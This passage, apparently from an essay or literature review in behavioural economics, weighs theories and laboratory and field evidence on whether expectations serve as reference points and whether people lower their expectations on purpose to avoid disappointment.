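Only the created likelihoods hypothesis conflicts with rational expectations, and the evidence for it is less direct. The good outcomes that participants called "likely" happened far more often than the bad outcomes they called "likely", so people seem to need a higher probability before calling a good outcome likely. They might do this to protect themselves from disappointment, as Zeckhauser and Viscusi think. But people may also use "likely" as a warning when the outcome is bad, just as a doctor might call a serious complication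 likely at a probability too low to call a full recovery likely. To tell these explanations apart, it would help to know whether people's numerical estimates are equally lopsided, and whether they become less so when there is nothing to be disappointed about.

Zeckhauser and Viscusi also argue that created likelihoods help explain why, in prospect theory, people give too little weight to very probable good events and too much to improbable bad ones. This is weaker support, because CPE agents with accurate beliefs can also behave as if they underrated their chances.

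Brunnermeier and Parker cite several studies in which people overestimate their chances of success, which is the opposite of what Zeckhauser and Viscusi describe. Gollier and Muermann's model can fit both, with a high k for the optimists and a low k for the pessimists. But unless someone measures k separately, fitting both is not much of an achievement, because a modeller who derives beliefs from an objective instead of choosing them directly is still free to choose k.

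### Can anyone believe something because it is comforting?

A defender of rational expectations can grant that a false belief would be pleasant and still deny that anyone could hold it for that reason. An employee who thinks the chance of a bonus is one half might decide to expect none, in order to be pleasantly surprised. Once they notice that this reason has nothing to do with whether the bonus is coming, they will go back to thinking the chance is one half.

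Brunnermeier and Parker's bettor would have the same difficulty. If they knew that they had chosen their 82 percent belief by the formula above, they could put 0.82 into it and calculate that the true probability is about 60 percent. Gollier and Muermann's agent does not need to calculate the true probabilities, because it already uses them to work out how disappointed it will be, while using its chosen probabilities to savour the future. Gollier and Muermann describe this as managing "some cognitive dissonance".

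Brunnermeier and Parker's main reply is that a "hard-wired and subconscious" process makes the choice, turning true probabilities into comfortable ones. The person who bets and enjoys looking forward has no access to this process and does not suspect that their beliefs are biased. This answers the objection, but only by dividing the agent into a part that responds to the true odds and a part that believes the false ones. It also changes the claim, because the employee's expectations are now managed by a subconscious process and not by the employee.

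Another reply is that people control their attention. They may begin with a hopeful impression and then decide how hard to question it. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people question it more when mistakes would be serious, and they note that professionals such as weather forecasters make very accurate predictions. This is plausible, but refusing to look at evidence is not enough to create a bias. An employee who avoids asking about the bonus still thinks the chance is one half. To become more hopeful, they would have to stop looking as soon as they saw something encouraging, and then overlook why they had stopped. And if the amount of questioning depends on the true risks, some part of the employee must already have some idea of them. So selective attention also requires a divided agent, or at least one that does not notice its own habits.

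Selective memory could have the same effect. Suppose the employee gets a bonus in half of all years, remembers every year with a bonus, and forgets half of the years without one. Two thirds of the years they remember had a bonus, which gives them exactly the belief that the employee with k = 1 wants. But if they know that they forget bad years, they can correct for it and arrive at one half again. Brunnermeier and Parker mention models of both kinds, including one by Sendhil Mullainathan in which people with poor recall form expectations as if they remembered everything. This reply therefore assumes that the agent forgets and fails to allow for its forgetting, but not that one part of the agent knows the truth while another part is deceived.

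Beliefs might also shift towards or away from what people want without anybody choosing them. In *Priors and Desires*, beliefs depend on the payoffs of the action the agent has chosen. Suppose a picnic is worth 10 in good weather and 0 in rain, the true chance of good weather is 50 percent, and staying at home is worth 5.5. An optimist who has decided on the picnic might come to think the chance is 70 percent, which makes the picnic worth 7 and confirms the decision. An optimist who has decided to stay at home has no stake in the weather and values the picnic at 5, so that decision also stands. A pessimist may have no decision that stands. If home is worth 4.5, the picnic looks better until they choose it, and then the chance of good weather seems to drop to 30 percent and home looks better. This agent does not have to be forgetful, and no part of them has to pick a comforting belief, but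 they must not notice that their view of the weather changes with their plans.

All of these replies are harder to use in support of Zeckhauser and Viscusi's second hypothesis, that people recognise the effect of their estimates and manage them deliberately. Its best defence is probably that evidence is often vague. If everything the employee knows is compatible with a chance anywhere between 40 and 60 percent, they can settle on 40 without contradicting the evidence, and knowing their motive gives them no better estimate to return to. Brunnermeier and Parker similarly suggest that agents who know their beliefs may be biased should be able to hold only beliefs whose errors they cannot detect. *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024) replaces this kind of strict limit with a penalty for departing from prior beliefs. The model is about optimism, but the paper notes that it extends easily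 to pessimism, where such a penalty could also keep people from expecting the worst.

An agent might avoid the difficulty by choosing its reference point and leaving its beliefs alone. In *Optimal Reference Points and Anticipation* (Sarver 2012), the agent makes this choice consciously. A higher reference point makes anticipation more pleasant but later losses more likely. The employee could then know that the chance of a bonus is one half and still decide to count anything above zero as a gain. The employee doesn't need to forget anything or have a divided mind, but their feelings must follow the standard they have set. If people feel gains and losses relative to what they believed, as Kőszegi and Rabin assume, the employee will be disappointed to get nothing, whatever standard they chose.

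## Evidence on whether expectations serve as reference points

Theories of disappointment differ on how much control people have over their expectations, but nearly all assume that people feel gains and losses relative to those expectations. If this assumption is wrong, nobody has a reason to lower their expectations. Economists have tested it mainly in laboratories, by changing what people can expect to get and keeping everything else the same. If people instead compare outcomes with the status quo, these changes should not affect their choices.

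### Working for money one might not get

In *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011) asked 120 students in Bonn to count the zeros in tables of zeros and ones. Each correct table added 20 cents to a student's earnings, and students could stop whenever they liked within an hour. Before starting, each student chose one of two sealed envelopes. One entitled the student to whatever they had earned, and the other to a fixed sum instead, which was €3 for half of the students and €7 for the rest. Students opened their envelopes only after they had stopped working.

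A student who cares only about money and effort should ignore the fixed sum, because working longer changes neither its size nor the chance of getting it. A student who dislikes disappointment should want the two possible payments to be close together, so that getting the smaller one hurts less. If w is the piece rate, the expected benefit of counting one more table is

½w + ¼η(λ − 1)w when earnings are below the fixed sum
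½w − ¼η(λ − 1)w when earnings are above it

With η = 1 and λ = 2, this is 15 cents below the fixed sum and 5 cents above it. A student who would count another table for 10 cents but not for 5 should therefore stop when their earnings equal the fixed sum. A higher fixed sum should also make students work longer on average. Both predictions were correct:

| | Fixed sum of €3 | Fixed sum of €7 |
|---|---|---|
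| Average earnings on stopping | €7.37 | €9.22 |
| Average time worked | 31.7 minutes | 38.1 minutes |
| Stopped at exactly €3 | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| Stopped at exactly €7 | 3.3% | 16.7% |

Abeler and colleagues used two more groups of 60 to test whether students had stopped at €3 just because they had seen that number in the instructions. For one group, the cards offered "5 euros plus acquired earnings" or "8 euros". The number 3 never appeared, but stopping at €3 still made the two payments equal, and 13.3 percent of students stopped there. For the other group, the cards offered the student's earnings with or without an extra €3. The number was as prominent as before, but no amount of work could bring the payments closer together, and only 3.3 percent stopped at €3. This is good evidence that seeing the number was not what made students stop there.

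### Keeping a mug

Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, tested whether expecting to keep an object makes people less willing to trade it. They gave each of 45 people a mug and flipped a coin in front of them to set their chance of being able to swap it for a pen at either 10 or 90 percent. People with a 10 percent chance could expect to go home with the mug, so giving it up should have felt more like a loss. In this group, 77 percent chose to keep the mug, compared with 43 percent of those with a 90 percent chance.

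In an earlier version with 63 people, nobody saw a coin flip, and the result was the opposite. Of those with a 10 percent chance of a swap, 38 percent chose to keep the mug, compared with 71 percent of those with a 90 percent chance. Ericson and Fuster thought people might have taken the odds as a hint about what the mug was worth, and inferred that the pen was better if the experimenters would rarely let them have it.

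The same problem affects the counting experiment. Abeler and colleagues did not tell students that they had picked the fixed sum at random, so students may have taken it as a hint about how much work was reasonable. The extra groups don't rule this out, because a student facing "5 euros plus acquired earnings" and "8 euros" could still infer that €3 was a normal amount to earn. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, adds that some of the difference between the €3 and €7 groups occurred at earnings below €3 or above €7, where the theory predicts no difference.

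Ericson and Fuster ran a second experiment, with 112 people, in which one group had an 80 percent chance of getting a mug for free and the other a 10 percent chance. They asked each person for the lowest price they would accept for the mug. The group with the higher chance asked for 20 to 30 percent more.

### The 2016 replications

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals, including the counting experiment and the mug-pricing experiment. They used samples large enough for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Eleven of the 18 replications found a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and effects averaged about two thirds of their original size.

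Neither of the two experiments on expectations was among the eleven. When the counting experiment was repeated with 318 people, the effect was 36 percent of its original size, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 16 percent of the time. When the mug experiment was repeated with 262 people, the effect on prices was 69 percent of its original size, and the corresponding probability was 5.5 percent, just above the usual cutoff of 5 percent.

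The second result still mildly supports the theory. If the true effect is 69 percent of the original one, a replication of this size would have had only about a 60 percent chance of reaching significance. The counting result is more damaging, because the effect is much smaller and students might have treated the fixed sum as a hint in the replication too.

### Experiments that found no effect, or the wrong one

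Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, used more extreme odds. Each of 102 people tossed a coin that assigned them a mug or a pen. One group had a 99 percent chance of having to take the assigned item and a 1 percent chance of getting whichever item they chose. For the other group, these chances were reversed. Everyone took a quiz to check that they understood the odds.

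If people follow their preferred personal equilibrium (PPE), with η = 1 and λ = 3, someone with a 1 percent chance of a free choice should give up an assigned mug only for a pen they value more than twice as much. This threshold falls to 1.5 times as much with a 90 percent chance and 1.04 times with a 99 percent chance. Raising the chance from 1 to 99 percent should therefore remove nearly all of the attachment to the assigned item, while Ericson and Fuster's odds should remove only part of it.

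Heffetz and List found no evidence that expecting to keep an item makes people more likely to choose it. When people would almost certainly have to take the assigned item, those assigned the mug were 8 percentage points more likely to choose it than those assigned the pen. When people would almost certainly get a free choice, the gap was 17 points. The difference between these gaps was not significant, but it was in the opposite direction from what expectation-based reference points predict. In a second experiment, with 434 people, neither the item assigned by coin toss nor the odds of having to take it had a clear effect on choices.

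Expectations may matter only when people feel they own something. In later experiments, Heffetz and List told people that the assigned item was theirs and used odds of 10 and 90 percent, like Ericson and Fuster. The gap was again larger when people would probably get a free choice, at 31 points against 11 in one experiment and 16 against 8 in another. The published article, *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?* (2014), concludes that being assigned an item can affect what people choose, but that expectations do not play a large part in this. According to Heffetz, each of the article's experiments is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the 34 points Ericson and Fuster found.

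These results are a problem for PPE but not necessarily for personal equilibrium (PE) in general. When a free choice is likely, both keeping and swapping can be plans that a person would carry out. People who stick to the same plan whatever the odds are still in a PE, though not always the best one. But because PE can allow both plans, it predicts much less than PPE.

The counting task has also produced results that the theory does not predict. Gneezy, Goette, Sprenger and Zimmermann (2017), in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, repeated it with fixed sums of $0, $3, $7 and $14. Heffetz reports that people worked less when the fixed sum was $3 than when it was $7, as the theory predicts. But they worked about as much with $0 or $14 as with $7, although the theory predicts the least work at $0 and the most at $14.

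In three other treatments, everyone knew they might get either $0 or $14 in place of their earnings, and only the odds differed. Since the amounts were the same for everyone, they could not serve as different hints. Effort should have risen with the chance of getting $14. Instead, it fell sharply when that chance rose from one eighth to one quarter, then recovered to slightly above its starting level at three eighths. Heffetz knows of no model that explains this pattern.

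### Do opposite reactions cancel out?

All of these tests assume that losses weigh more than gains for everyone. But some people may be gain-seeking, meaning that they enjoy a gain more than they dislike an equal loss (λ below 1). A gain-seeking student in the counting experiment would want the two payments to be far apart and should react to the fixed sum in the opposite way from a loss-averse one. Expectations could then matter to everyone but have little effect on the average.

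*De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) tested whether expectations serve as reference points by measuring each person's attitude to gains and losses before changing their expectations. In the first experiment, 500 students in San Diego said how many lines of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at each of 30 piece rates. Some rates were fixed, and others were a coin toss between a high rate and a low one. A loss-averse person offers to do less work when the rate is uncertain, and a gain-seeking person offers to do more. Of the 453 students with usable data, 71 percent were estimated to be loss-averse and 29 percent gain-seeking, although half of the individual estimates were too imprecise to tell which.

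The students then chose how much to work for a 50 percent chance of earning 20 cents a line. Otherwise they would get $20 or nothing, however much they had done. In the low-expectation condition, the chance of $20 was 5 percent and the chance of nothing was 45 percent. In the high-expectation condition, these were reversed. With η = 1, the expected benefit of transcribing one more line is:

| λ | Low expectations | High expectations |
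|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (gain-seeking) | 12 cents | 8 cents |
| 1 (neutral) | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 2 (loss-averse) | 6 cents | 14 cents |

On average, students offered about 26 percent more work when expectations were high. The effect was larger for more loss-averse students, though the correlation was modest (0.18). Gain-seeking students should have offered less work when expectations were high, but on average they offered slightly more.

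This is better evidence than the original counting experiment, because every student saw both $20 and $0 in both conditions. Students who made both choices may have guessed that they were supposed to answer differently when the odds changed, but the results are similar, though noisier, using only each student's first choice.

The second experiment, with 1,024 people in Bonn, used objects. Participants first received one of two objects and rated both. Campos-Mercade and colleagues counted people as more loss-averse if they had an unusually strong preference for whichever object they had received. Participants then received one of a new pair of objects and chose whether to keep it or swap it for the other. For some, the choice was final, but for others, there was a 50 percent chance that the experimenters would make the swap anyway. People in the second group who chose to keep their object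 didn't know which of the two they would end up with, while those who chose to swap did. The chance of a forced swap should therefore make loss-averse people more willing to swap and gain-seeking people less willing.

On average, the chance of a forced swap made no difference, and 38 percent of people chose to swap in each condition. But its effect varied with λ. According to the fitted regression, it made people with a λ of 0.5 about 23 percentage points less likely to swap, and people with a λ of 2 about 10 points more likely. A general fondness for what one already has can't explain this, because it would make people less willing to swap in both conditions. Yet the people with the highest measured loss aversion were more willing than others to swap when they might have to do so anyway.

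Still, differences between people do not explain everything. The effect changed sign at a λ of about 1.5 instead of 1, so some people classified as loss-averse reacted like gain-seekers. Even with measured loss aversion included, the regression explains only 2 percent of the variation in who swapped. In the first experiment, a separate measure of loss aversion, based on choices between money lotteries, did not predict how students reacted to expectations. A mixture of loss-averse and gain-seeking people would also not easily produce the pattern that Gneezy and colleagues found, in which effort fell sharply and then fully recovered as the chance of $14 rose. As that chance rises, a loss-averse person should work steadily more and a gain-seeking person steadily less.

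If many people are gain-seeking, fewer people would want to avoid hope. Under choice-acclimating personal equilibrium (CPE), a free 10 percent chance of $100 was worth −$8 to an agent with η = 1 and λ = 3. For a gain-seeking agent with the same η and λ = 0.5, it is worth $14.50, which is more than the average winnings of $10. Gain-seeking people would still be happier with any given outcome if they had expected less, but they have no reason to give up a chance of winning when their expectations have to be accurate. Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite a review by Jonathan Chapman and others in which 22 percent of people in earlier laboratory studies were gain-seeking. In samples of the general population, the figure was as high as 59 percent.

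### Probabilities that have not sunk in

Heffetz proposes instead that the results conflict because laboratory participants often have too little time for their reference points to adjust. Five minutes is too short in Kőszegi and Rabin's example of the missing $100, and it is often all that participants get. They may understand the odds and pass a quiz on them without yet feeling that they are going to get a mug.

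Heffetz assigned 269 people in Jerusalem a water bottle or a chocolate bar by coin toss. A later die roll would decide whether they got the assigned item or the one they chose, and the chance of a free choice was one in six or five in six, depending on the group. Before that roll, some participants rolled a die 18 times, coloured a square blue for each four and red for anything else, and answered questions about their own chances. Others did the same exercise but coloured the squares by whether the number was odd or even, which had nothing to do with their chances. A second experiment, with 211 people, repeated only the first exercise.

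Heffetz combined these results with the comparable ones from Heffetz and List, for a total of 822 people. The table gives the effect of the coin toss on what people chose, in percentage points:

| | Free choice likely | Free choice unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant exercise or none | 21 | 7 |
| Relevant exercise | 2 | 20 |

With the relevant exercise, people were attached to the assigned item mainly when they expected to end up with it, as the theory suggests. A contrast at least this large between the two rows would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time.

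This is promising, but it doesn't fully fit the theory. With η = 1 and λ = 3, PPE predicts the same attachment whether the chance of a free choice is one in six or five in six, not that attachment will almost vanish in the second case. Heffetz also had no theory of what makes a probability sink in and designed the exercise largely by intuition. In two further experiments, with 127 and 120 people, similar exercises did not make effort in the counting task depend significantly on expectations. Sinking in therefore explains, at best, only the conflict between the experiments with objects.

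If Heffetz is right, someone who wants a lower reference point has to get used to the lower expectation, not just adopt it in time.

### Football, auctions and taxis

Outside the laboratory, people have longer to form expectations, but researchers must find a way to measure them. Betting odds are an unusually good measure. Card and Dahl (2011), in *Family Violence and Football*, compared the point spreads for professional American football games with police reports of violence on the same Sundays. When the home team lost after bookmakers had predicted a win by four points or more, violence at home by men against their wives and girlfriends rose by about 10 percent. When the home team lost a game that bookmakers had expected to be close, violence rose little or not at all. Unexpected wins also had little effect, which fits the idea that losses weigh more than gains.

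These men had all seen their team lose, so a status quo reference point cannot easily explain why some losses led to more violence than others. Card and Dahl also found no sign that the half-time score changed what people compared the result with, which suggests that reference points lag behind beliefs. The study is good evidence that expectations affect how bad a loss feels, but because an outburst of violence is not a considered choice, it is weaker evidence that people take this into account when they plan.

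Backus, Blake, Masterov and Tadelis found in *Expectation, Disappointment, and Exit* (2022) that new eBay bidders who lost an auction were more likely to stop using the site if they had been the highest bidder for longer. Holding the lead presumably made them more confident of winning, and so more disappointed when they lost. Time in the lead is a less direct measure of expectations than a point spread, since people who lead for a long time may differ from other bidders in other ways.

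Abeler and colleagues describe a study of New York taxi drivers by Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng, who used the drivers' average earnings on each day of the week to measure what they expected to earn. The drivers seemed to aim for both an income and a number of hours close to what they could expect. However, a driver's average earnings also reflect the driver's habits, so it is hard to tell whether the drivers were avoiding a loss or just following a routine.

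### How large a part expectations play

Expectations probably form part of the reference point, but a smaller part than in Kőszegi and Rabin's formula. The support from effort tasks is stronger now than after the failed replication of 2016, because the 2026 experiment found a sizeable average effect without giving different groups different hints. The evidence from objects is weaker, because the average effect is close to zero and the predicted pattern appears only with a separate measure of loss aversion or a session of rolling dice.

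Campos-Mercade and colleagues think that the theory leaves something out, perhaps the status quo or limits on people's attention. In their first experiment, loss-averse students reacted less strongly to the change in expectations than their measured loss aversion implied. Measurement error could explain some of this, and so could a reference point that depends only partly on expectations.

If expectations only partly determined the reference point, the incentive to expect less would be weaker but would not disappear. Suppose the reference point is the average of the expectation and the status quo. Lowering the expectation by one dollar then lowers the reference point by only 50 cents. With η = 1 and λ = 2, someone who will fall short of the reference point gains 1 unit of utility from this instead of 2, and someone who will exceed it gains 0.5 instead of 1.

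The laboratory tests also changed people's expectations by changing the actual odds. A student who expected $20 more than another student was in fact more likely to get it. So the tests bear most directly on people whose expectations are accurate. An employee who has a one-half chance of a bonus but talks themselves into expecting none might not feel the same relief as someone who had good reason to expect nothing.

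## Evidence on whether people lower their expectations on purpose

Even if expectations serve as reference points, people might not lower them on purpose, either because they can't or because it never occurs to them to try. For example, a small bonus can disappoint an employee who did nothing beforehand to expect less. Psychologists have looked for expectation management in the predictions people make while they wait for news, and economists have looked for it in people's choices.

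### Predictions fall as the news gets closer

Bracing is psychologists' term for lowering one's predictions to prepare for bad news. *Forsaking Optimism* (Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd, 2006) describes a study in which students predicted their score on the same exam four times. A month before the exam, they predicted higher scores than they later got. After the exam, their predictions were more realistic. As the professor called out names and handed back the papers, they predicted lower scores than they had earned.

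Only the last of these steps is a problem for rational expectations. People who start out too optimistic should lower their predictions as they learn more, but their predictions should not fall below the actual outcomes on average.

Villano, Kraus and colleagues followed 625 chemistry students through four or five exams each in *The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations* (2024). The students predicted their grade within half an hour of finishing an exam, and again two to four days later, just before they could see the grade. On average, the second prediction was 2.7 points lower on a 100-point scale. It was lower in 43 percent of cases, the same in 45 percent and higher in 12 percent. Students lowered their predictions most at the first exam of the semester and after a disappointing result. Those who had scored 10 points below their prediction on the previous exam lowered their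 prediction for the next exam by about 1.2 points more than those who had predicted correctly.

People seem to lower their expectations only in some situations. In *Blessed are those who expect nothing* (van Dijk, Zeelenberg and van der Pligt, 2003), participants lowered their estimates of a test score only when they expected to receive personally relevant feedback soon. *No evidence for short-timescale temporal declines in expectations* (Bennett, 2022) found no such change during 12-second waits for the result of a gamble. Sixty people estimated their chances of winning at different moments in the wait. Another 60 could sell the gamble for slightly less than its average value, so anyone who had become pessimistic had a financial reason to sell. Neither group became more pessimistic as the result approached. But participants could work out the odds from cards on the screen, which left little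 room for pessimism, and a win was worth only about three cents in the first group, which gave them little reason to prepare for a loss.

### New information, modesty or nerves

People could lower their predictions because they learn something. In *Causes and Consequences of Expectation Trajectories*, a study of Californians waiting for a vote on legalising cannabis, well-informed voters were likely to lower their expectations of success as the vote approached. The measure failed, so they may simply have been following the news. *Grade prediction in the middle east* reports that students revised their predictions after sitting an exam, with the weakest students, who had been the most overoptimistic, lowering theirs the most. However, the good students became too pessimistic, which is harder to explain as learning.

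New information could explain the results of Villano and colleagues. They think this is unlikely, because new information should have raised predictions as well as lowered them. But if students leave the exam too optimistic, most of them will get bad news when they compare answers with friends. The experiment by van Dijk and colleagues is better evidence, because participants can't learn anything about how well they did from the date of the feedback.

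Other experiments gave everyone the same odds. In *Bracing for Loss*, Shepperd, Findley-Klein and colleagues (2000) told 78 students that the registrar had made a billing error affecting 25 percent of the student body. Some heard that affected students would get a $78 bill in three weeks, and others heard that they would get a $78 refund. Students who were short of money thought a bill more likely than other students did. In later experiments, such students were pessimistic about their own chances but not about a friend's, and past experience with billing errors did not explain the difference. In another experiment, described by Carroll and colleagues, researchers told students that 20 percent of people like them tested positive for a serious medical condition, which the researchers had made up. Only students who expected to take the test put their own chance above 20 percent, and their estimates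 rose while they waited.

These experiments also make modesty a less convincing explanation for pessimistic predictions. A student might predict a low grade to avoid looking foolish when the marks come out, but has no reason to be modest about a billing error.

They are therefore the best support for the view that people choose their beliefs, within limits. But the refund condition does not fit Zeckhauser and Viscusi's claim that people also make pessimistic estimates of good outcomes. Students estimated the chance of a refund at close to 25 percent whether or not they needed the money, even though they also had a reason to expect less, since an unexpected refund would have pleased them more than an expected one.

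A biased belief also need not be deliberate. In *Mental Simulations, Affect, and Subjective Confidence*, students who had to imagine better outcomes a month before an exam felt worse, and were no more confident than students on exam day. Pessimism may simply result from nerves and from what people are thinking about. People's own explanations are inconclusive. *Ready for the Worst?* (Kalokerinos, Moeck and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people said that they braced to avoid disappointment. But Shepperd and colleagues report that students in an earlier study most often gave nervousness as the reason they had become pessimistic just before getting their exams back.

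A better test changes what people believe about the strategy. Someone who aims low to avoid disappointment should do so less after learning that it may not work. Cho and Cho (2018), in *On Averting Negative Emotion*, had students read one of two articles and then choose the return they would aim for in a stock-picking task. One article explained how badly people predict their own feelings, and the other described ways to avoid disappointment. Among students who were especially concerned with preventing failure, the average target was 13.1 percent after the first article and 11.0 percent after the second. The other students' targets did not differ significantly between the two articles. The first article may have raised targets or the second may have lowered them, but either way some students seem to have chosen their targets partly for emotional reasons. However, a target is easier to choose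 than a belief, so the result fits Sarver's theory of chosen reference points better than theories of chosen beliefs.

Some people also predict failure to make themselves work harder, a habit called defensive pessimism. It can't explain why predictions keep falling after an exam, when there is no more work to do. It is also almost the reverse of goal-setting theories, in which high expectations motivate people.

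### Whether pessimism softens the blow

If bracing works, pessimists should feel better than optimists who get the same news. Golub, Gilbert and Wilson (2009), in *Anticipating One's Troubles*, gave students a personality test that supposedly sorted people into three types, from best to worst. While the students waited for a psychologist's verdict, a computer told some that they had a 91 percent chance of being the best type and others that they had a 91 percent chance of being the worst. Golub and colleagues then gave everyone in one experiment bad news and everyone in the other good news. The table shows happiness minus disappointment, on a scale from −12 to 12:

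| | Before the news: expected good / expected bad | After the news: expected good / expected bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news (36 students) | 6.0 / 0.2 | 2.3 / 1.0 |
| Good news (39 students) | 3.8 / 0.1 | 3.9 / 4.7 |

Pessimists felt much worse than optimists while they waited, but two minutes after the news the two groups did not differ significantly. Golub and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few students, the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit of pessimism. They also surveyed 138 students about a midterm exam. Pessimists felt worse than optimists three days before getting their grades, and a day afterwards they felt no better than optimists with the same grades.

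*The costs of optimism and the benefits of pessimism* (2010) found nearly the opposite. Among students with the same exam score, those who had predicted a higher one felt no better just before hearing their score and worse just after. Kalokerinos and colleagues point out that this study measured feelings immediately, while the survey by Golub and colleagues measured them a day later. But timing can't explain the laboratory results, where the delay was only two minutes.

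Villano and colleagues measured feelings repeatedly for 12 hours after students saw their grades. They compared students who had braced by lowering their predictions with students who had raised theirs, controlling for how far the grade was from the first prediction. In the first hour, among students who fell short by up to 11 points, those who had braced felt less bad. Bracing did not help with larger shortfalls. After eight hours, it no longer helped anyone who had fallen short, but among students who had done much better than they first predicted, those who had braced still felt better. Nobody assigned students to brace, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

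Many older studies correlate people's mood with the gap between their result and their prediction. Golub and colleagues repeat a warning from the psychologists Margaret Marshall and Jonathon Brown that this can mislead. A good result improves people's mood and also increases the gap, so the two would be correlated even if predictions had no effect on feelings. Marshall and Brown's study of 81 students, which Jarrett (2006) describes in *Why it's best not to expect the worst*, also counts against the idea that expecting the worst protects people.

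Feeling bad before a stressful event does not seem to soften the reaction to it. Kalokerinos and colleagues surveyed 101 Belgian students ten times a day around the release of their first university grades, and 73 people before and after a stressful laboratory task. Those who felt worse beforehand reacted more negatively than the others, or about the same.

Pessimism probably softens moderately bad news, but not for long. One reason may be that people forget the standard they set. In another experiment by Cho and Cho, students chose a target return and then learned that their portfolio had earned almost exactly that. Students with low targets were more disappointed than those with high targets (5.4 versus 3.1 out of 9), as expected, since they had also earned less. But when the feedback reminded students of their targets, the low-target group's disappointment was only 3.0. The reminder also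 reduced disappointment in the high-target group, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

The timing of bracing fits Gollier and Muermann's model, in which people lose less by being pessimistic when little of the wait is left. But if reference points lag behind beliefs, as Kőszegi and Rabin assume, a student who becomes pessimistic while the professor is handing back the papers does so too late to lower the reference point. The short-lived relief that Villano and colleagues found suggests that at least part of the reference point can adjust within a few days.

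### What bracing does to learning

People learn to predict by noticing their mistakes, and bracing could make those mistakes harder to interpret. A student who first expects 80, lowers this to 70 and then gets 72 might conclude that they predicted about right, although their first prediction was 8 points too high.

Villano and colleagues found that students who lowered their predictions more made less accurate predictions straight after the next exam. Lowering a prediction by 10 points went with an error only about 0.9 points larger the next time. Bracing may not be the cause. A student with erratic grades will be disappointed more often, which leads to more bracing, and will also find the next grade harder to predict.

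If bracing does impair learning, it partly sustains itself, because worse predictions lead to more disappointments, which lead to more bracing. Models of chosen beliefs in which the agent chooses only once leave out this harm.

### Leaving out a favourite school

People can also lower their expectations by giving up a chance at something they want. School assignment offers a natural test of whether they do this, because many places use a procedure called deferred acceptance. Applicants rank the schools and are first considered at their top choice. Schools provisionally keep the applicants they prefer and reject the rest, who are then considered at their next choice, and so on. Being rejected by one school doesn't hurt an applicant's chances at the next, so an applicant who cares only about where they end up has no reason to leave out a favourite school, however unlikely it is to accept them.

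Applicants and laboratory participants often fail to rank their options truthfully. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2022), in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, argue that this may be a way to avoid disappointment, though economists usually treat it as a mistake. Applicants may rank a long-shot school low to avoid getting their hopes up, just as an agent may refuse a free raffle ticket. The paper reanalysed an experiment by Shengwu Li in which people ranked sums of money, so the truthful ranking was obvious, and found that a model with loss aversion around expectations fitted the choices better than one without it.

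In *Deferred Acceptance with News Utility* (2022), Dreyfuss, Glicksohn, Heffetz and Romm tested the idea with 500 people, who each played ten simulated school assignment problems. Participants either applied to schools or received offers from them, and either submitted a full ranking or decided step by step. They departed from their true preferences least when they received offers step by step, and most when competition was strong. The departures that news utility predicted were also common.

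Confusion could produce some of the same results. Someone who wrongly thinks that a hopeless application wastes a place on the list will also leave out competitive schools, and choosing between offers may cause less confusion because it is easier than planning a ranking. Carelessness could also play a role, since omitting a school that would almost certainly reject you barely affects your chances. But it is harder for confusion or carelessness to explain why particular departures match the predictions, and this match is the best reason to think that disappointment plays some part.

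If it does, these experiments support the view that people's choices set their expectations, because someone who could choose their beliefs would list the school and expect a rejection.

People who avoid a risk of disappointment may still feel regret later. Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues (2000), in *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies*, distinguish disappointment from regret, which follows a choice that turns out worse than the alternative. In their research, people associated regret more with outcomes they had chosen and disappointment more with outcomes decided at random. An applicant who leaves a school off their list avoids the disappointment of rejection but might regret not having tried.

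### Lotteries worth less than their worst prize

Gneezy, List and Wu (2006), in *The Uncertainty Effect*, found that people would pay less for a lottery than for its worst prize. One group would pay an average of about $26 for a $50 gift certificate, while another would pay only about $16 for a lottery that gave them either a $50 or a $100 certificate.

Under choice-acclimating personal equilibrium (CPE), people can value a gamble below its worst outcome. If gain-loss utility has a weight of η = 1 and the loss-aversion coefficient is λ = 3, an even chance of $50 or $100 has an average of $75 and a penalty of $25 for spread, so it is worth exactly as much as a certain $50. With a higher λ, it is worth less. For the gamble and the certain $50 to be valued in the ratio of 16 to 26, λ would have to be about 4.5, which is very strong loss aversion. CPE also applies only when people commit to a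 choice well before the outcome is known.

Later studies disagree about whether people really pay less for a lottery than for its worse prize. Uri Simonsohn reproduced the effect in 2009 and argued that misunderstanding did not explain it. In the same year, Gideon Keren and Martijn Willemsen found that it disappeared when they excluded people who had misunderstood the lottery. Ondřej Rydval and colleagues used a physical lottery that was hard to misinterpret, and people paid more for it than for its worse prize. In 2013, Yang, Vosgerau and Loewenstein found the effect when they called the item a lottery ticket or a gamble, but not when they called it a gift certificate of uncertain value.

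The wording result is very hard to explain by disappointment, because the possible prizes and their chances were the same under either name. The uncertainty effect is therefore weak evidence that people avoid getting their hopes up. Some people probably misunderstood the offer, and others may just dislike paying for anything that sounds like gambling.

### Whether people see their own losses coming

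People can manage a feeling on purpose only if they foresee it. Imas, Sadoff and Samek (2017) tested this foresight in *Do People Anticipate Loss Aversion?* by comparing two contracts with identical payoffs. Under the first, people earned a reward if they performed well. Under the second, they received the reward at the start and lost it if they performed badly. A loss-averse person should work harder under the second contract, but should prefer the first if they foresee the pain of losing the reward.

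People worked harder under the contract that gave them something to lose, but they still preferred it. One explanation is that they didn't foresee how a loss would feel and simply liked getting the reward early. Imas and colleagues found suggestive evidence that people instead foresaw their loss aversion and used it to make themselves work. If so, they were raising their reference points on purpose, as in theories of goal setting.

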